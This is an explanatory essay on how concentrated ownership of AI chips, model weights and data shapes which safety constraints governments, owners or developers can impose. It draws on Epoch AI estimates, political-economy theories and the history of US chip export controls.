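# How concentrated ownership of compute and AI models affects which safety rules can be imposed

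## Compute, data and model weights, and who holds them

To build a large AI model, like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, a company uses computing capacity and data to produce a file of numbers called the model's weights. A few companies own most of the computing capacity and a few own the strongest models, but the two groups only partly overlap. Governments, customers and developers all try to set safety constraints on AI, which are requirements or limits on training, testing, release or use that are meant to reduce harm. People disagree about who can set these constraints. Some think the power belongs to whoever owns the hardware and models, while others think it comes from elsewhere, such as the law.

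### Chips and files

Compute is the computing capacity, mostly specialised chips in data centres, that developers use to train and run AI models. During training, a program gives the model a stretch of text, the model guesses what comes next, and the program adjusts the model's numbers to make the next guess slightly less wrong. After trillions of words, the numbers hold a good deal of information about language and the world. Running the finished model to answer a question, which engineers call inference, takes far less computation each time, but a popular product has to do it for an enormous number of people. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, used about half of its compute in 2025 for inference and the rest for research and training, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Epoch AI is a research group that estimates how much AI hardware exists and who has it.

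Training data is the material a model learns from, such as web pages, books, computer code, images, and examples that people have written or graded for the purpose. Model weights are the numbers that training produces. Anyone who has the weights and enough chips can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, run and alter, and a model released this way is called an open-weight model.

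Economists call a good rival if one person's use of it keeps others from using it at the same time. Chips are rival. Google rents some of its chips to Anthropic, the developer of Claude, and Google's own AI laboratory, Google DeepMind, has to do without them, as Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) points out. Files are non-rival, since a holder can copy one and lose nothing. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all serve Claude to their own cloud customers, and no copy of the weights takes anything away from another. (The chips that run the copies are a different matter.)

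Chips are easier to control than model weights. A seller can refuse to ship a chip, and an owner can switch it off, but nobody can recall weights once they get out. Still, weights do nothing without hardware, and someone who has the weights of a very large model but only an ordinary laptop can't practically run it. Control of chips therefore gives some control over models even after the weights get out, though mostly over their use at scale.

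### Who owns the chips

Epoch AI estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. The industry calls these very large data-centre owners hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google owned the most, with about a quarter of the world total, the equivalent of some five million Nvidia H100 chips. Most of Google's compute came from TPUs, which it designs itself.

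Nearly all of these figures are in H100-equivalents. Epoch AI calculates them by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by an H100's, then multiplying by the number of chips. One of Google's recent TPUs can do about 2.3 times as many operations as an H100, so a million of them count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents. The unit leaves out memory, software and the connections between chips. Epoch AI calls the conversion approximate and considers it most accurate for training. It can be misleading for running models. Epoch AI's *AI chips* reported in November 2026 that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long tasks with software tools) grew by a factor of 4.6 in a year, while compute measured in H100-equivalents grew by a factor of 2.6.

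No public register records who owns which chips, so ownership shares have to be estimated. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how this is done. Most of the work concerns Nvidia's chips, which make up most of the world total. In most quarters, Nvidia told investors that roughly half of its data-centre revenue came from its largest cloud customers. Epoch AI uses financial analysts' estimates to divide that half among the individual companies, then compares the result with what each company spent on buildings and equipment. For 2025 this gives Microsoft about 21% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue, Meta 13%, and Amazon and Google 9% each. The evidence on Oracle is thinner and consists mainly of one analyst firm's estimate for 2024. Epoch AI counts all the chips that Google and Amazon designed for themselves as owned by those companies. It then runs a simulation that draws many values for each uncertain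 quantity to produce a range.

The 71% figure is approximate. Epoch AI's newsletter gave the same comparison as about two-thirds, up from about 60%. Chip vendors also book revenue weeks or months before the chips are running in a data centre, and the data leave out smuggled chips. Leaving out smuggled chips barely affects the hyperscalers' share but matters a lot for China, whose companies owned just over 5% of the total by the official count. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* separately estimates smuggled chips at 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025 (range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or roughly a third of all the compute in China.

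Epoch AI has since added figures by country, based on customs records. They show that 72% of the AI compute produced since 2022 ended up in the United States and about 10% in China. These shares are by location and do not replace the ownership figures, because American companies build data centres abroad and Chinese companies rent capacity abroad.

The latest figures for ownership by company are from the end of 2025, and they are becoming outdated. Epoch AI finds that the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5 times a year. Sales in the last quarter of 2025 added around four million H100-equivalents to the some 16 million sold before. If the trend held, the world's stock roughly doubled between then and the end of September 2026. The owners may have changed too, because Broadcom, which manufactures TPUs with Google, has begun to supply them for other buyers, so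 we can no longer assume that every TPU belongs to Google.

### Who uses them

The best-known developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, own very little of the hardware they use. The table gives Epoch AI's estimates for the five developers it believes had the most compute at the end of 2025.

| Developer | Compute in use, median estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% interval | Where the chips come from |
|---|---|---|---|
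| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million | Rented, mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million | Its parent company, Google |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million | Rented, mainly from Amazon and Google |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million | Its parent company, Meta, with some rented |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million | Mostly its own |

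These estimates vary in quality. OpenAI disclosed that the data centres it uses had 1.9 gigawatts of electrical power at the end of 2025, and Epoch AI converted this into a number of chips using the known power consumption of each Nvidia model. A second calculation, based on OpenAI's reported spending on cloud services, gave 1.64 million, which is close to the first. Anthropic has published nothing comparable, so the estimate of its capacity rests mainly on a memo that OpenAI, its main competitor, wrote for investors. The memo put Anthropic's capacity at about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Reported spending suggests a ratio nearer 42%, though cheaper chips and a late surge in capacity could explain the difference.

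The estimate of Google DeepMind's compute has a wide range because outsiders do not know how Google divides its compute. A large part goes to cloud customers, and another part goes to search, advertising and other products. For this reason, Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) warns against inferring a laboratory's resources from its parent company's. Google owned around three times as much compute as OpenAI rented, but it is still unclear whether Google DeepMind or OpenAI had more available.

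Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that the five together probably used less than half of the world's compute, though it describes its estimates as more tentative than the group's usual data work. The share depends on the delay between a vendor recording a chip's sale and the chip running in a data centre. About 16 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025 if the delay was three months, or about 12 million if it was six. The medians in the table add up to 6.1 million, which is 38% of the larger total and 51% of the smaller (adding medians is crude, but good enough here). "Under half" is therefore a safe conclusion if the delay was three months, but only about as likely as not if it was six.

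The rest of the chips serve less prominent developers, open-weight models, the systems that choose posts and advertisements on social media, and work on images, biology or robotics. A rule that works only through the five developers would miss all of these uses. Working through the five hyperscalers would cover more of the hardware, but would only indirectly reach the people who decide what to train.

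This may not last. OpenAI roughly quadrupled its compute in 2024 and again in 2025, while the world's stock tripled in 2025. Epoch AI gives an illustration in which OpenAI and Anthropic start with 20% of the world's compute between them and keep growing a third faster than everyone else. Their share would double in two and a half years and reach about 80% within five. But two years of data are weak evidence of a trend, and Epoch AI also doubts that the industry can pay for such growth for long. Companies' roles are changing too. SpaceXAI had been the only developer in the table that mostly used its own chips and kept them to itself, but in 2026 it agreed to rent an entire data centre to Anthropic.

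### Owner, tenant and holder of a copy

Epoch AI uses the word "owner" informally in its chip figures. If an AI developer rents chips, Epoch AI counts them as the cloud company's, and it advises against using its figures to work out who owns which assets in the financial sense. Anthropic's newest hardware shows why. *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (Epoch AI, 2026) describes an arrangement in which AI XPV Platform, a company that exists only for this transaction, borrows up to $34.5 billion, buys racks of TPUs and leases them to Anthropic for five years. Funds managed by Apollo, an investment firm, lead the lenders. Broadcom has promised to cover part of the losses on $30 billion of the debt. If Anthropic stops paying, Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the racks.

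So the legal owner of those chips is close to a shell company, and the lenders and Broadcom have rights they can use if a payment fails. None of the rights in Epoch AI's account depends on what Anthropic trains or whom its models serve. Anthropic decides what runs on the chips as long as it pays. Owning compute gives control over AI only where the owner also has a say in operations, as Google has over its own data centres, or where the contract allows the owner to cut a customer off. Cloud contracts vary on whether they allow this.

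Similarly, one party can own a model while another holds a copy of it. The owner has the legal right to license the model, price it and attach conditions, while the holder has the physical means to run it. Usually one company is both, but cloud companies also serve OpenAI's and Anthropic's models from their own machines. Epoch AI notes that the developer may then lack operational control of the chips. Since April 2026, OpenAI has received no share of the revenue when Microsoft serves its models this way. Microsoft is a known company bound by a contract, whereas someone who downloads an open-weight model is bound at most by a licence, and the developer cannot disable their copy.

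### Concentrated in what sense?

The forum post *Distinguishing ways AI can be “concentrated”* separates three kinds of concentration. Development is concentrated when a small number of organisations build most of the leading models. Service provision is concentrated when few companies host models and sell access to them. Development can be concentrated even if service provision is not, because a single developer could license its model to hundreds of hosts. The third kind concerns control over what AI systems do, which could range from one government directing every important system to billions of users each directing their own. The post finds that development is clearly concentrating, service provision is moderately concentrating, and control is still diffuse.

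One commenter replied that the three form a chain. Whoever has the hardware and software can cut everyone else off, so users have control only as long as the provider allows it. The post's author answered that Amazon ultimately controls the servers it rents out, but it depends on customers' fees and so lets them run what they like. Contracts and law could also bind an AI host as they bind a bank that holds someone's deposits. The author conceded that apparent control might be illusory, and that a government could end the arrangement by nationalising the companies.

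Both are right, but about different powers. Users direct the system from day to day, and the host can stop it. For most purposes directing it matters more, but a safety constraint is very often an instruction to stop or to refrain, so a party that can only stop things may be well placed to impose one. The commenter's argument also requires that the host can afford to use its veto, which the commenter does not show. A cloud company that shuts out a customer worth billions of dollars a year loses that revenue.

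The post also has no category for hardware ownership. It treats compute as one measure of how concentrated development is, which would work if developers owned their chips. But OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all the chips they use, so concentration of chip ownership needs its own category.

### What it takes to impose a constraint

Anyone who imposes a safety constraint has to know that the activity is happening, be able to stop it, and be able to check that the other side complied. How hard each is depends on the constraint.

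The bluntest way to control a developer is for a government or supplier to deny it inputs it cannot do without, such as chips or cloud services. This works only if the supplier knows who the real buyer is, which a chain of resellers can obscure, and controls a product that the buyer cannot get elsewhere. Chips are easier to withhold than files because they are physical, expensive and made by few companies. But it is hard to check where chips go after they are sold. Epoch AI's upper estimate of chips smuggled to China is more than five times its lower one, a range that reliable tracing would have narrowed.

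Limits on training, such as a cap on size or a pause until some safeguard is ready, require more detailed knowledge. Whoever imposes them must find out that a training run is under way and how large it is. The developer knows this, but a cloud company knows how many chips a tenant has and for how long, not what the tenant is training. Epoch AI estimates that a developer with a million H100-equivalents could carry out dozens of runs on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at the same time. In 2024, most of OpenAI's research compute went into experiments rather than the final training of any model. An outside regulator without the power to demand records would be in much the same position as Epoch AI, which after a good deal of work can place Google DeepMind's compute between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents. Stopping a run is easier than finding it, since either the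 developer or the owner of the chips can stop it.

Owning data centres does little to help anyone impose rules on testing and disclosure. These rules require a developer to test its model for dangerous abilities, such as breaking into computer systems, and to report the results. Enforcing them takes access to the model, people who can judge the results, and a penalty for failing to report or reporting falsely. Independent testers can check a report by repeating the tests. A legislature can set the penalty without owning any chips, and a large customer can write the same requirements into a contract.

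Safeguards at release include training a model to refuse certain requests, filtering out dangerous answers, and limiting access to approved users. The company that runs the service can best impose them because every request passes through its machines. It can also change the settings quickly and watch for attempts to get around the safeguards. This control depends on keeping the weights from outsiders, who could alter a copy and run it without the safeguards, probably without the developer finding out.

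Restrictions on use forbid particular purposes or customers. To enforce them, a provider must examine at least some traffic to learn what its users are doing, and it must be willing to close paying customers' accounts. If a cloud company serves the model, the developer may have to rely on that company to monitor traffic and close accounts. Courts can also punish people for what they did with a model, regardless of who owns the chips and weights, but they generally act after the harm, and they need evidence and a defendant they can reach.

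### Why data gives little control

Training requires data as well as compute, but data holders have had little power to restrict it. Most of the text that developers train on came from the open web or from published books and code. Many parties hold copies of it, so a publisher that refuses permission removes only one source among millions, and the developer can usually replace it with something similar. Developers can also use an existing model to write new training material. In distillation, a developer trains one model on the outputs of another so that it acquires some of the same abilities. This gives the developer some of the benefit of data it never collected.

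Data holders also have less leverage than chip owners once a model has been trained. A chip owner can stop the model from running by withdrawing its chips, but withdrawing data at that point has no effect because the trained model runs without it. Outsiders cannot easily check what a model was trained on if the developer does not disclose it, since the weights contain no index of sources. Publishers and authors can sue under copyright law, and some have obtained payment, but this only settles who profits from the text and does not limit what the model may do.

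Data that has never been public is the exception. A laboratory with unpublished measurements of how changes to a virus affect its spread can keep them private and out of reach of web crawlers. Refusing access then limits who can use the data, much as it does with chips, but only until somebody copies it.

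## Materialist accounts of who can set limits on AI, and the rival accounts

Materialists argue that whoever controls what a society needs for production sets the terms on which everyone else works, and that laws and common beliefs come to fit those terms. This claim goes much further than saying that a company has some power over a developer if it can refuse them chips. If it holds for AI, the owners of compute and models decide which safety constraints exist, and legislatures mostly enact what those owners will accept.

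Three other accounts compete with the materialist one. On the legal account, states can force owners to obey, so the law determines which limits apply to AI. On the capture account, owners shape the law, so looking at who has formal authority is misleading. On the copying account, software can be copied and spread, so nobody's control over it lasts.

### Marx on ownership and law

Karl Marx summarized the idea in 1859, in the preface to *A Contribution to the Critique of Political Economy*. As a newspaper editor in the 1840s, he had to write about the theft of wood from forests and the division of landed property, and he was embarrassed by how little he knew about economic interests. His later studies convinced him that nobody could understand law by studying law alone.

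Marx starts from the fact that people have to produce things to live, and that to do so they enter into relations they did not choose. A farm labourer, for example, needs land that somebody else owns. Marx calls the sum of these relations the economic structure of society, "the real foundation" on which law and politics rest, and he thinks people's ideas correspond to it as well. He argues that as technology changes, property arrangements that once helped production start to hold it back. People then fight over these arrangements, and when the economic structure changes, law and politics change too.

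Applied to AI, the argument would be that a developer accepts the terms of whoever owns the chips it needs, politicians avoid rules that might drive away the owner's investment, and people who use the systems every day come to see the arrangement as normal. Only the first step involves a refusal, and the later ones are slower and much harder to observe.

Marx's preface is hard to test for two reasons. He writes that law and politics follow the economic foundation "sooner or later", which sets no deadline. He also describes property relations as the relations of production put into legal terms, but if ownership is partly a legal fact, law can't simply be a result of ownership. A materialist can avoid the second problem by looking at effective control, meaning who can in practice run the chips or switch them off, whoever holds legal title, and by that test Anthropic controls the TPUs it leases.

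### Strange on structural power

Susan Strange, a British scholar of international political economy, tied power less closely to production. In *States and Markets* (1988), which Gwynn quotes at length in *Trade as a Secondary Structure*, she described structural power, the ability to shape the conditions in which others act without giving them orders. She contrasted it with relational power, the more familiar ability to get someone to do a particular thing. A cloud company uses relational power when it tells a developer not to release a model. It uses structural power when it decides which chips to buy, how long contracts run and which customers to serve first, even if it has no opinion about developers' models.

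Strange named four sources of structural power: control over security, production, credit and knowledge. In AI, different parties hold these. States control security, chip makers and data-centre owners control much of production, and lenders control credit. Developers control knowledge because they decide who gets access to their models. Unlike Marx, Strange did not claim that production governs the other three. She also thought that power over knowledge might be partly outside any state's control.

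She argued against scholars who believed that the United States had lost its dominance in the 1970s and 1980s. She answered that the US government and the corporations dependent on it still had their structural power and had only changed their minds about how to use it.

Haggart and Germain (2025), in *Strangely inspired*, want to revive Strange's approach and give knowledge a larger place in it. They stress that, for Strange, researchers must investigate who holds structural power in a given situation, never assume it. They also take up a complaint by the political scientist Carla Norrlöf that Strange's benchmarks are imprecise and that she never properly explained how the four structures interact. This matters a good deal for AI, because a list of four sources of power doesn't show who will prevail when a lender, a chip owner, a developer and a government all want different things.

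The most direct application to AI, Herrera's *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), has the same difficulty. It locates structural power in control over finance, infrastructure, supply chains, standards, cloud platforms and regulation, among other things. Herrera acknowledges that he has not tested these concepts and leaves that to later researchers.

### Whittaker on who pays for AI research

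Meredith Whittaker applied this kind of reasoning to AI research. She co-founded the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies. In *The Steep Cost of Capture*, Whittaker (2021) argues that the AI advances of the previous decade came from the data and compute that a few large companies had accumulated, not from fundamental scientific breakthroughs. Academics who wanted to work on the leading methods therefore needed those companies' resources, which gave the companies influence over what people know and do not know about AI. She compares this with the Cold War, when the US military shaped academic research and punished some dissenters.

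Biometric Update's *Big Tech control over AI research* summarises her examples, which include industry-funded doctorates, company offices on university campuses, and a partnership in which Amazon and the US National Science Foundation set out to define fairness. In passages that Casilli, a professor in Paris, circulated to a mailing list, she adds that companies fund their weakest critics and promote technical remedies that treat discrimination as a bug in the code. *Capital and CHI*, a 2025 paper on research into how people use computers, makes a similar case about what it calls "technological capture".

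Concentrated ownership matters for safety constraints mainly because it affects what lawmakers know. Even if no company withholds chips, most of the people able to check on developers may depend on the companies they would be checking. A legislature could then have all the legal powers it needs and still ask the wrong questions.

Whittaker's examples show that companies have the means to influence research. They are weaker evidence that companies change its conclusions, because showing that would require a comparison with similar researchers who did not need the companies' money. The best-known individual case is evidence both for and against Whittaker's view. Google fired the AI researcher Timnit Gebru after she criticised its work on large language models, which is what Whittaker would expect. But a year later Gebru opened an independent institute with $3.7 million from foundations, which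 is enough to fund a good deal of criticism, though far too little to train a frontier model.

In 2021 the US government was planning a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) to give academics public compute, an apparent remedy for concentrated ownership. Two research organisations, the AI Now Institute and Data & Society, objected that the government could only build it in the short to medium term by licensing infrastructure from the same large companies. Whittaker told FedScoop, a news site about government technology, that the plan amounted to a large subsidy for them. Google and IBM replied, in FedScoop's *Big Tech promotes multi-cloud model to democratize access to NAIRR*, that no company would have a monopoly if the resource used several cloud providers. Using several providers would reduce the power of any one of them, but academics would still depend on them as a group. The reply therefore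 works only if those companies compete over the terms they offer and do not share an interest in what gets studied.

Whittaker's account needs some adjustment. She treats data and compute as a pair, whereas Tan and Thelen, who study the business of cloud companies, argue that compute is now the crucial resource and data is not. Her division between powerful and dependent firms is also questionable. In a 2024 speech accepting the Helmut Schmidt Future Prize, she said that only a handful of firms could create and deploy large-scale AI from start to finish, and that everyone else was licensing infrastructure. By that test OpenAI and Anthropic are dependent because they rent nearly all their chips, yet they build some of the strongest models. Renting may give their suppliers power over them, but that claim needs evidence.

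### Capitalism and the risk from AI

Other writers argue that concentrated ownership raises the risk of disaster. The AI Now Institute's *Compute and AI* argues that cloud companies protect their dominant position by racing to release products before they are ready. Some socialists extend this argument to human extinction. They argue that a company keeps the profit from a more capable system while everybody shares the risk of losing control of it, so the company will accept more risk than the public would. They add that once a system earns enough money, switching it off could be as hard as closing a stock exchange.

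States without capitalists have taken terrible risks too. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons, and it had the Chernobyl disaster and the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk. A socialist can answer that companies will push harder than governments, because they can concentrate on profit while governments have to weigh growth against unrest and popularity. That may well be true of AI today, but it makes private ownership one cause of risk among several.

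Matthew Butterick's *Extinction-level capitalism* is about the extinction of democracy, and its argument assumes that AI works as intended. Butterick is a lawyer and programmer who represents plaintiffs suing AI companies, so he is not a neutral observer. He borrows political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that a machine can have political effects because it works well. Winner's example was a mechanical tomato harvester that only the richer growers in California could afford. The number of growers fell from about 4,000 in the early 1960s to about 600 in 1973, and some 32,000 jobs disappeared.

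Butterick expects AI to do this on a much larger scale. If it replaces workers, they lose the bargaining power that comes from being needed. AI companies then supply them with cheap or free goods, perhaps including health care, and people side with the companies when they clash with the government. The goods would also be supplied under private contracts, so a company might be free to cut off someone for criticising it, whereas a government can't stop a critic's unemployment benefit for that reason.

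Butterick compares the result to countries that depend on oil revenue, where governments that need few taxes from their citizens have less reason to listen to them. Norway is a poor fit, because it found oil in the 1960s, put the surplus into a public fund now worth over $2 trillion, and is still a robust democracy, as he acknowledges. He answers that the wealth made Norway's government less disciplined and brought high dropout and unemployment rates. These problems are real, but they fall short of the loss of democracy that his argument predicts. Norway's case suggests that institutions built before the money arrives can survive it, which favours the legal account.

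Butterick also ends on a hopeful note, because he thinks that, for now, AI companies need the public more than the public needs them. His argument is therefore partly a prediction that the public can impose constraints today but will find it harder as AI replaces more workers. Nobody can test that prediction until AI has replaced many more of them.

Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who also works at OpenAI, accepts much of the materialist's starting point but rejects the conclusion. In his essay *All Watched Over* (2026), he cites Anthropic head Dario Amodei's description of advanced AI as "a country of geniuses in a data center" and asks whether the company that owns the data centre or the AI itself would rule this country. He agrees that intelligence grows with computing resources, so the strongest systems get bigger and more expensive, and only a few parties can afford them. He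 worries that concentrated power is the default. But he denies that the technology determines the outcome, because people, institutions and legislators can still choose how to trade efficiency and safety against individual freedom.

Barak doesn't explain how legislators would enforce such a choice if the owners resisted, and materialists doubt that they could. His question also needs a third candidate, because the company that owns the data centre is often not the company that built the AI.

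The Ideas Letter's *Socialism After AI* gives a reason to pay more attention to the people who design AI models than to those who own the compute. The essay criticises other socialists for treating technology as a neutral tool that a better government could take over. Product teams chose the chat window that makes a model feel like a companion, and safety filters reflect somebody's judgement about what a model may say. Much of this happens before any parliament debates it. If that is right, the people who design a model set many of its limits whether or not they own any chips, and a materialist has to specify which means of production gives its owners the power to set limits.

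### Law, capture and copying

The legal account holds that companies own data centres because courts and police protect their property, a point that gave Marx trouble. A state that protects property can also tax it, license it or seize it, and can imprison directors who disobey. Owners may bargain hard, but on this account a determined government can overrule them.

History gives this some support. *Socialism After AI* argues that Google's rise was inseparable from American control of communications infrastructure and from a political project to liberalise the internet. Strange's last paper, as summarised in *The 1990's*, an annotated bibliography of her work, made the broader point that economists had missed the part states played in making markets global. But a state that helped a company grow may still be unable to restrain it later. To do so, it needs the company's people or property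 within its reach, officials who can tell whether the company is obeying, and a willingness to accept the consequences. On this account, the US government is well placed because most of the world's AI compute is in the United States. A small country with no data centres may have little to bargain with except access to its market.

On the capture account, states have these powers, but companies can direct their use through regulatory capture, the process by which regulation comes to serve the regulated industry at the public's expense. Materialists also expect companies to win, but because others need what they own. On the capture account, companies win because legislators rely on their money, information and experts. A developer that rents all its compute can supply these too, so it could also capture a regulator.

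The two can also work together. *Infrastructural Capture* (2025), from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs, argues that the US federal government now runs on infrastructure and computing capacity provided by large technology companies, and that each step of privatisation deepens its dependence. Butterick argues that if a government bought shares in an AI company, as one AI executive reportedly proposed in 2026, it would also lose money by restricting that company.

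Capture is harder to prove than influence. Companies sometimes ask for rules that would also benefit the public. They also often disagree with each other, so a law that matches what one company wanted may be one its competitors opposed.

On the copying account, both owners and governments have less power to set limits, because neither can recall weights once they are out. If ten companies hold models with some dangerous ability and one publishes its weights, anyone with enough hardware can use that ability, and the other nine prevent little by keeping their models private. A law binds only the holders that a court can reach. Outsiders can also reproduce some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs.

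Materialists rightly point out that the copies need chips. If the strongest models keep getting bigger, as Barak expects, fewer people will be able to run them well. The copying account is therefore strongest for abilities that fit into small models and for uses where a few runs are enough to do harm. It is weaker for anything that requires serving millions of people.

### Four predictions

Each account becomes testable once it is tied to something that could go wrong for it.

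| Account | Prediction | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Materialist | A party that controls an input others can't soon replace gets the constraint it wants, or blocks one it opposes | It withholds the input, or threatens to, and the other side carries on without giving way |
| Legal | Owners obey a binding constraint they opposed if the government can reach them and penalise them | An owner openly breaks the rule and suffers no penalty large enough to matter |
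| Capture | The rules, as written or as enforced, end up close to what the affected companies asked for | A government passes and enforces a costly rule over the companies' united opposition |
| Copying | A constraint on some ability stops working soon after outsiders obtain weights that have it | Copies circulate for a year and the constraint still covers most use |

The year in the last row is arbitrary, but someone has to pick a period before looking at what happened. Otherwise a defender of the copying account can always say that more time is needed.

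These are predictions about tendencies, so a single failure would refute only the claim that an account always holds. Many events also fit more than one account. If a government forbids a chip maker to sell to some buyer and the buyer falls behind, both the law and control over a scarce input had an effect, so the event doesn't help in choosing between the legal and materialist accounts. Cases where the owner, the government and the developer want different things are more useful. Comparisons also help. If one company behaves differently in two countries with different laws, the law may explain the difference, since ownership is the same. If companies that own their chips respond to the same law differently from companies that rent them, ownership may be the reason.

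### The problem of circularity

Materialists can easily make their prediction unfalsifiable without meaning to. For example, a cloud company might threaten to cut off a developer unless it delays a model. If the developer delays, a materialist would credit the company's control of the chips. If the developer refuses and keeps its service, a materialist could reply that the real material power was the developer's payments. If both results count as confirmation, the account can't predict which one will happen.

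Strange's work makes this mistake easy to make. Her later book *The Retreat of the State* (1996) defines power as the ability to affect outcomes so that one's own preferences take precedence over those of others. By that definition, whoever prevailed had the power, so citing their power doesn't explain why they prevailed. Listing many sources of power causes a similar problem. Herrera counts control over regulation as structural power, so a government that beat a chip owner by passing a law would also confirm his account.

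Anyone testing the materialist account has to establish who controls what before looking at the result, by listing the inputs an activity needs, who can withhold each of them, how long the other side would take to find a substitute, and how much withholding would harm the party that did it. Evidence of what each side wanted also has to come from what it said or did before the dispute, since losers have reasons to pretend afterwards that they wanted the result. "Material" has to mean things like chips, data centres, weights and the money to pay for them, because if it also covers police and courts, the materialist account includes the legal one.

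Materialists have a good reply to the charge of circularity. Marx thought that people could determine changes in the economic conditions of production "with the precision of natural science", separately from the legal and political forms in which they fight over them. An investigator can count chips and read contracts before the outcome of a dispute is known. Outcomes can be useful evidence too. Haggart and Germain defend Strange's practice of tracking power through decisions and their results. This practice is not circular if the investigator uses one set of disputes to judge who is powerful and then predicts the results of another.

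Materialists can also argue that studying only open disputes makes owners look weaker than they are. Where an owner's power is greatest, nobody proposes a rule that the owner would reject, so there is no dispute to study. Whittaker's argument about research is similar. If academics cannot afford to investigate a question, they never produce a finding that a company would have to suppress.

This is the materialist's best argument and also the easiest to abuse. The absence of a rule isn't evidence that an owner prevented it, since it may be that nobody wanted the rule. To support the claim, a materialist would need evidence of the missing proposals, such as drafts that legislators dropped after a company objected, or research topics that academics take up only when they get compute from somewhere else. Studies of open disputes can't supply that evidence, but they can test the narrower claim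 that control of a scarce input, identified beforehand, lets its holder win when others resist.

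## US export controls on AI chips

Since October 2022 the US government has restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China, mainly to slow Chinese work on AI with military uses. Nvidia, the American company that designs most of the world's AI chips, wants to sell more of them there, and Chinese developers want to buy them. The controls are a good first test of whether holding an input gives power over what others do with AI, because the three parties disagree openly and it was clear before the dispute began that chips were the scarce input.

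### Why chips are easier to control than other inputs

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) lists four properties that make chips a good place for a government to intervene. Large-scale AI work is detectable, because it takes thousands of chips in a data centre that draws a great deal of power. Chips are excludable, meaning a seller can keep them from a particular buyer. Computing power is quantifiable, so officials can write a limit as a number. A few companies dominate several steps in making the chips.

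US export rules quantify a chip's performance as total processing performance (TPP), its peak speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. An Nvidia H100 can do about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. An exporter can get this figure from a data sheet, and a laboratory can check it.

The first and third properties, that compute is detectable and quantifiable, hold only in some cases. Smuggling works because a crate of chips is much easier to hide than a data centre. A company's total compute is also harder to measure than the speed of one chip, as Epoch AI's wide estimates for Google DeepMind show. Sastry and colleagues also warn that better algorithms reduce the compute a given ability requires, and that some specialised models could be dangerous without needing much compute.

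### The supply chain and its chokepoints

Engineers design an AI chip with specialised software. A factory then makes the circuits on silicon, using lithography machines to print patterns with light and other tools to deposit and etch thin layers of material. Another supplier provides high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacks of fast memory chips beside the processor that feed it data. Each step depends on a few companies, and therefore on the governments with legal authority over them.

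| Step | Leading companies | Government that can block it directly |
|---|---|---|
| Chip design | Nvidia, AMD | United States |
| Design software | Cadence and a few others | Mainly the United States |
| Lithography machines | ASML, the only maker of the most advanced type | Netherlands |
| Other chipmaking tools | Applied Materials, Tokyo Electron | United States, Japan |
| Fabrication | TSMC | Taiwan |
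| High-bandwidth memory | SK Hynix, Samsung | South Korea |

*Weaponized Interdependence* (2019), by the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman, describes how governments use such positions. Many global networks run through a few hubs, and a state with legal authority over a hub can cut others off from it. Farrell and Newman call this the chokepoint effect. Concentrated production creates the chokepoint, but a state also needs laws and agencies that let it use it, so the idea combines the materialist and legal accounts. Nvidia's dominance in chip design therefore gives Washington the power to cut others off from advanced chips, though Nvidia would prefer that Washington not use it.

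US export controls also apply to activity abroad. The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025) describes the main instrument, the foreign direct product rule. In 2020 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department agency that licenses exports, used the rule to control chips made for the Chinese company Huawei by any firm using American technology, software or equipment. BIS later extended this approach to other chips and chipmaking tools. It also penalizes violations. BIS's *News and Updates* (2026) records that the German company Bosch agreed in June 2026 to a $36 million penalty for sending Huawei sensors and software produced outside the United States.

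China also has chokepoints. In 2025 BIS told makers of chip-design software that they needed licences to sell to China, then withdrew the requirement in July, after China agreed to resume licensing exports of rare earth magnets to American firms. This fits the materialist prediction better than almost anything else in the dispute, because China held an input that American manufacturers could not soon replace, and the US government gave up a restriction to get it back. But China withheld the magnets through export licences, so here too a state used law to control the input.

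### The controls from 2022 to the H200

Until 2022 the United States mostly restricted particular Chinese companies by adding them to its Entity List, which names foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. On 7 October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security also restricted advanced chips and the tools for making them, as described in its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The rule covered Nvidia's best AI chips at the time, the A100 and H100.

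Nvidia quickly designed chips that the export rule did not cover. The rule depended partly on how fast chips exchange data with each other, so Nvidia cut that speed from 600 to 400 gigabytes per second and sold the slower chips in China as the A800 and H800. The Chinese developer DeepSeek used H800s for a language model. BIS closed this gap on 17 October 2023. According to Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard*, it replaced the test of connection speed with one of performance density, a chip's processing performance relative to its area, and extended licensing to 43 countries to catch resale. Nvidia then designed the H20, which has much less processing power than the H100 but enough fast memory to run finished models well. Numerical limits are easy to enforce, but they also let chip designers work out exactly how powerful the next chip can be.

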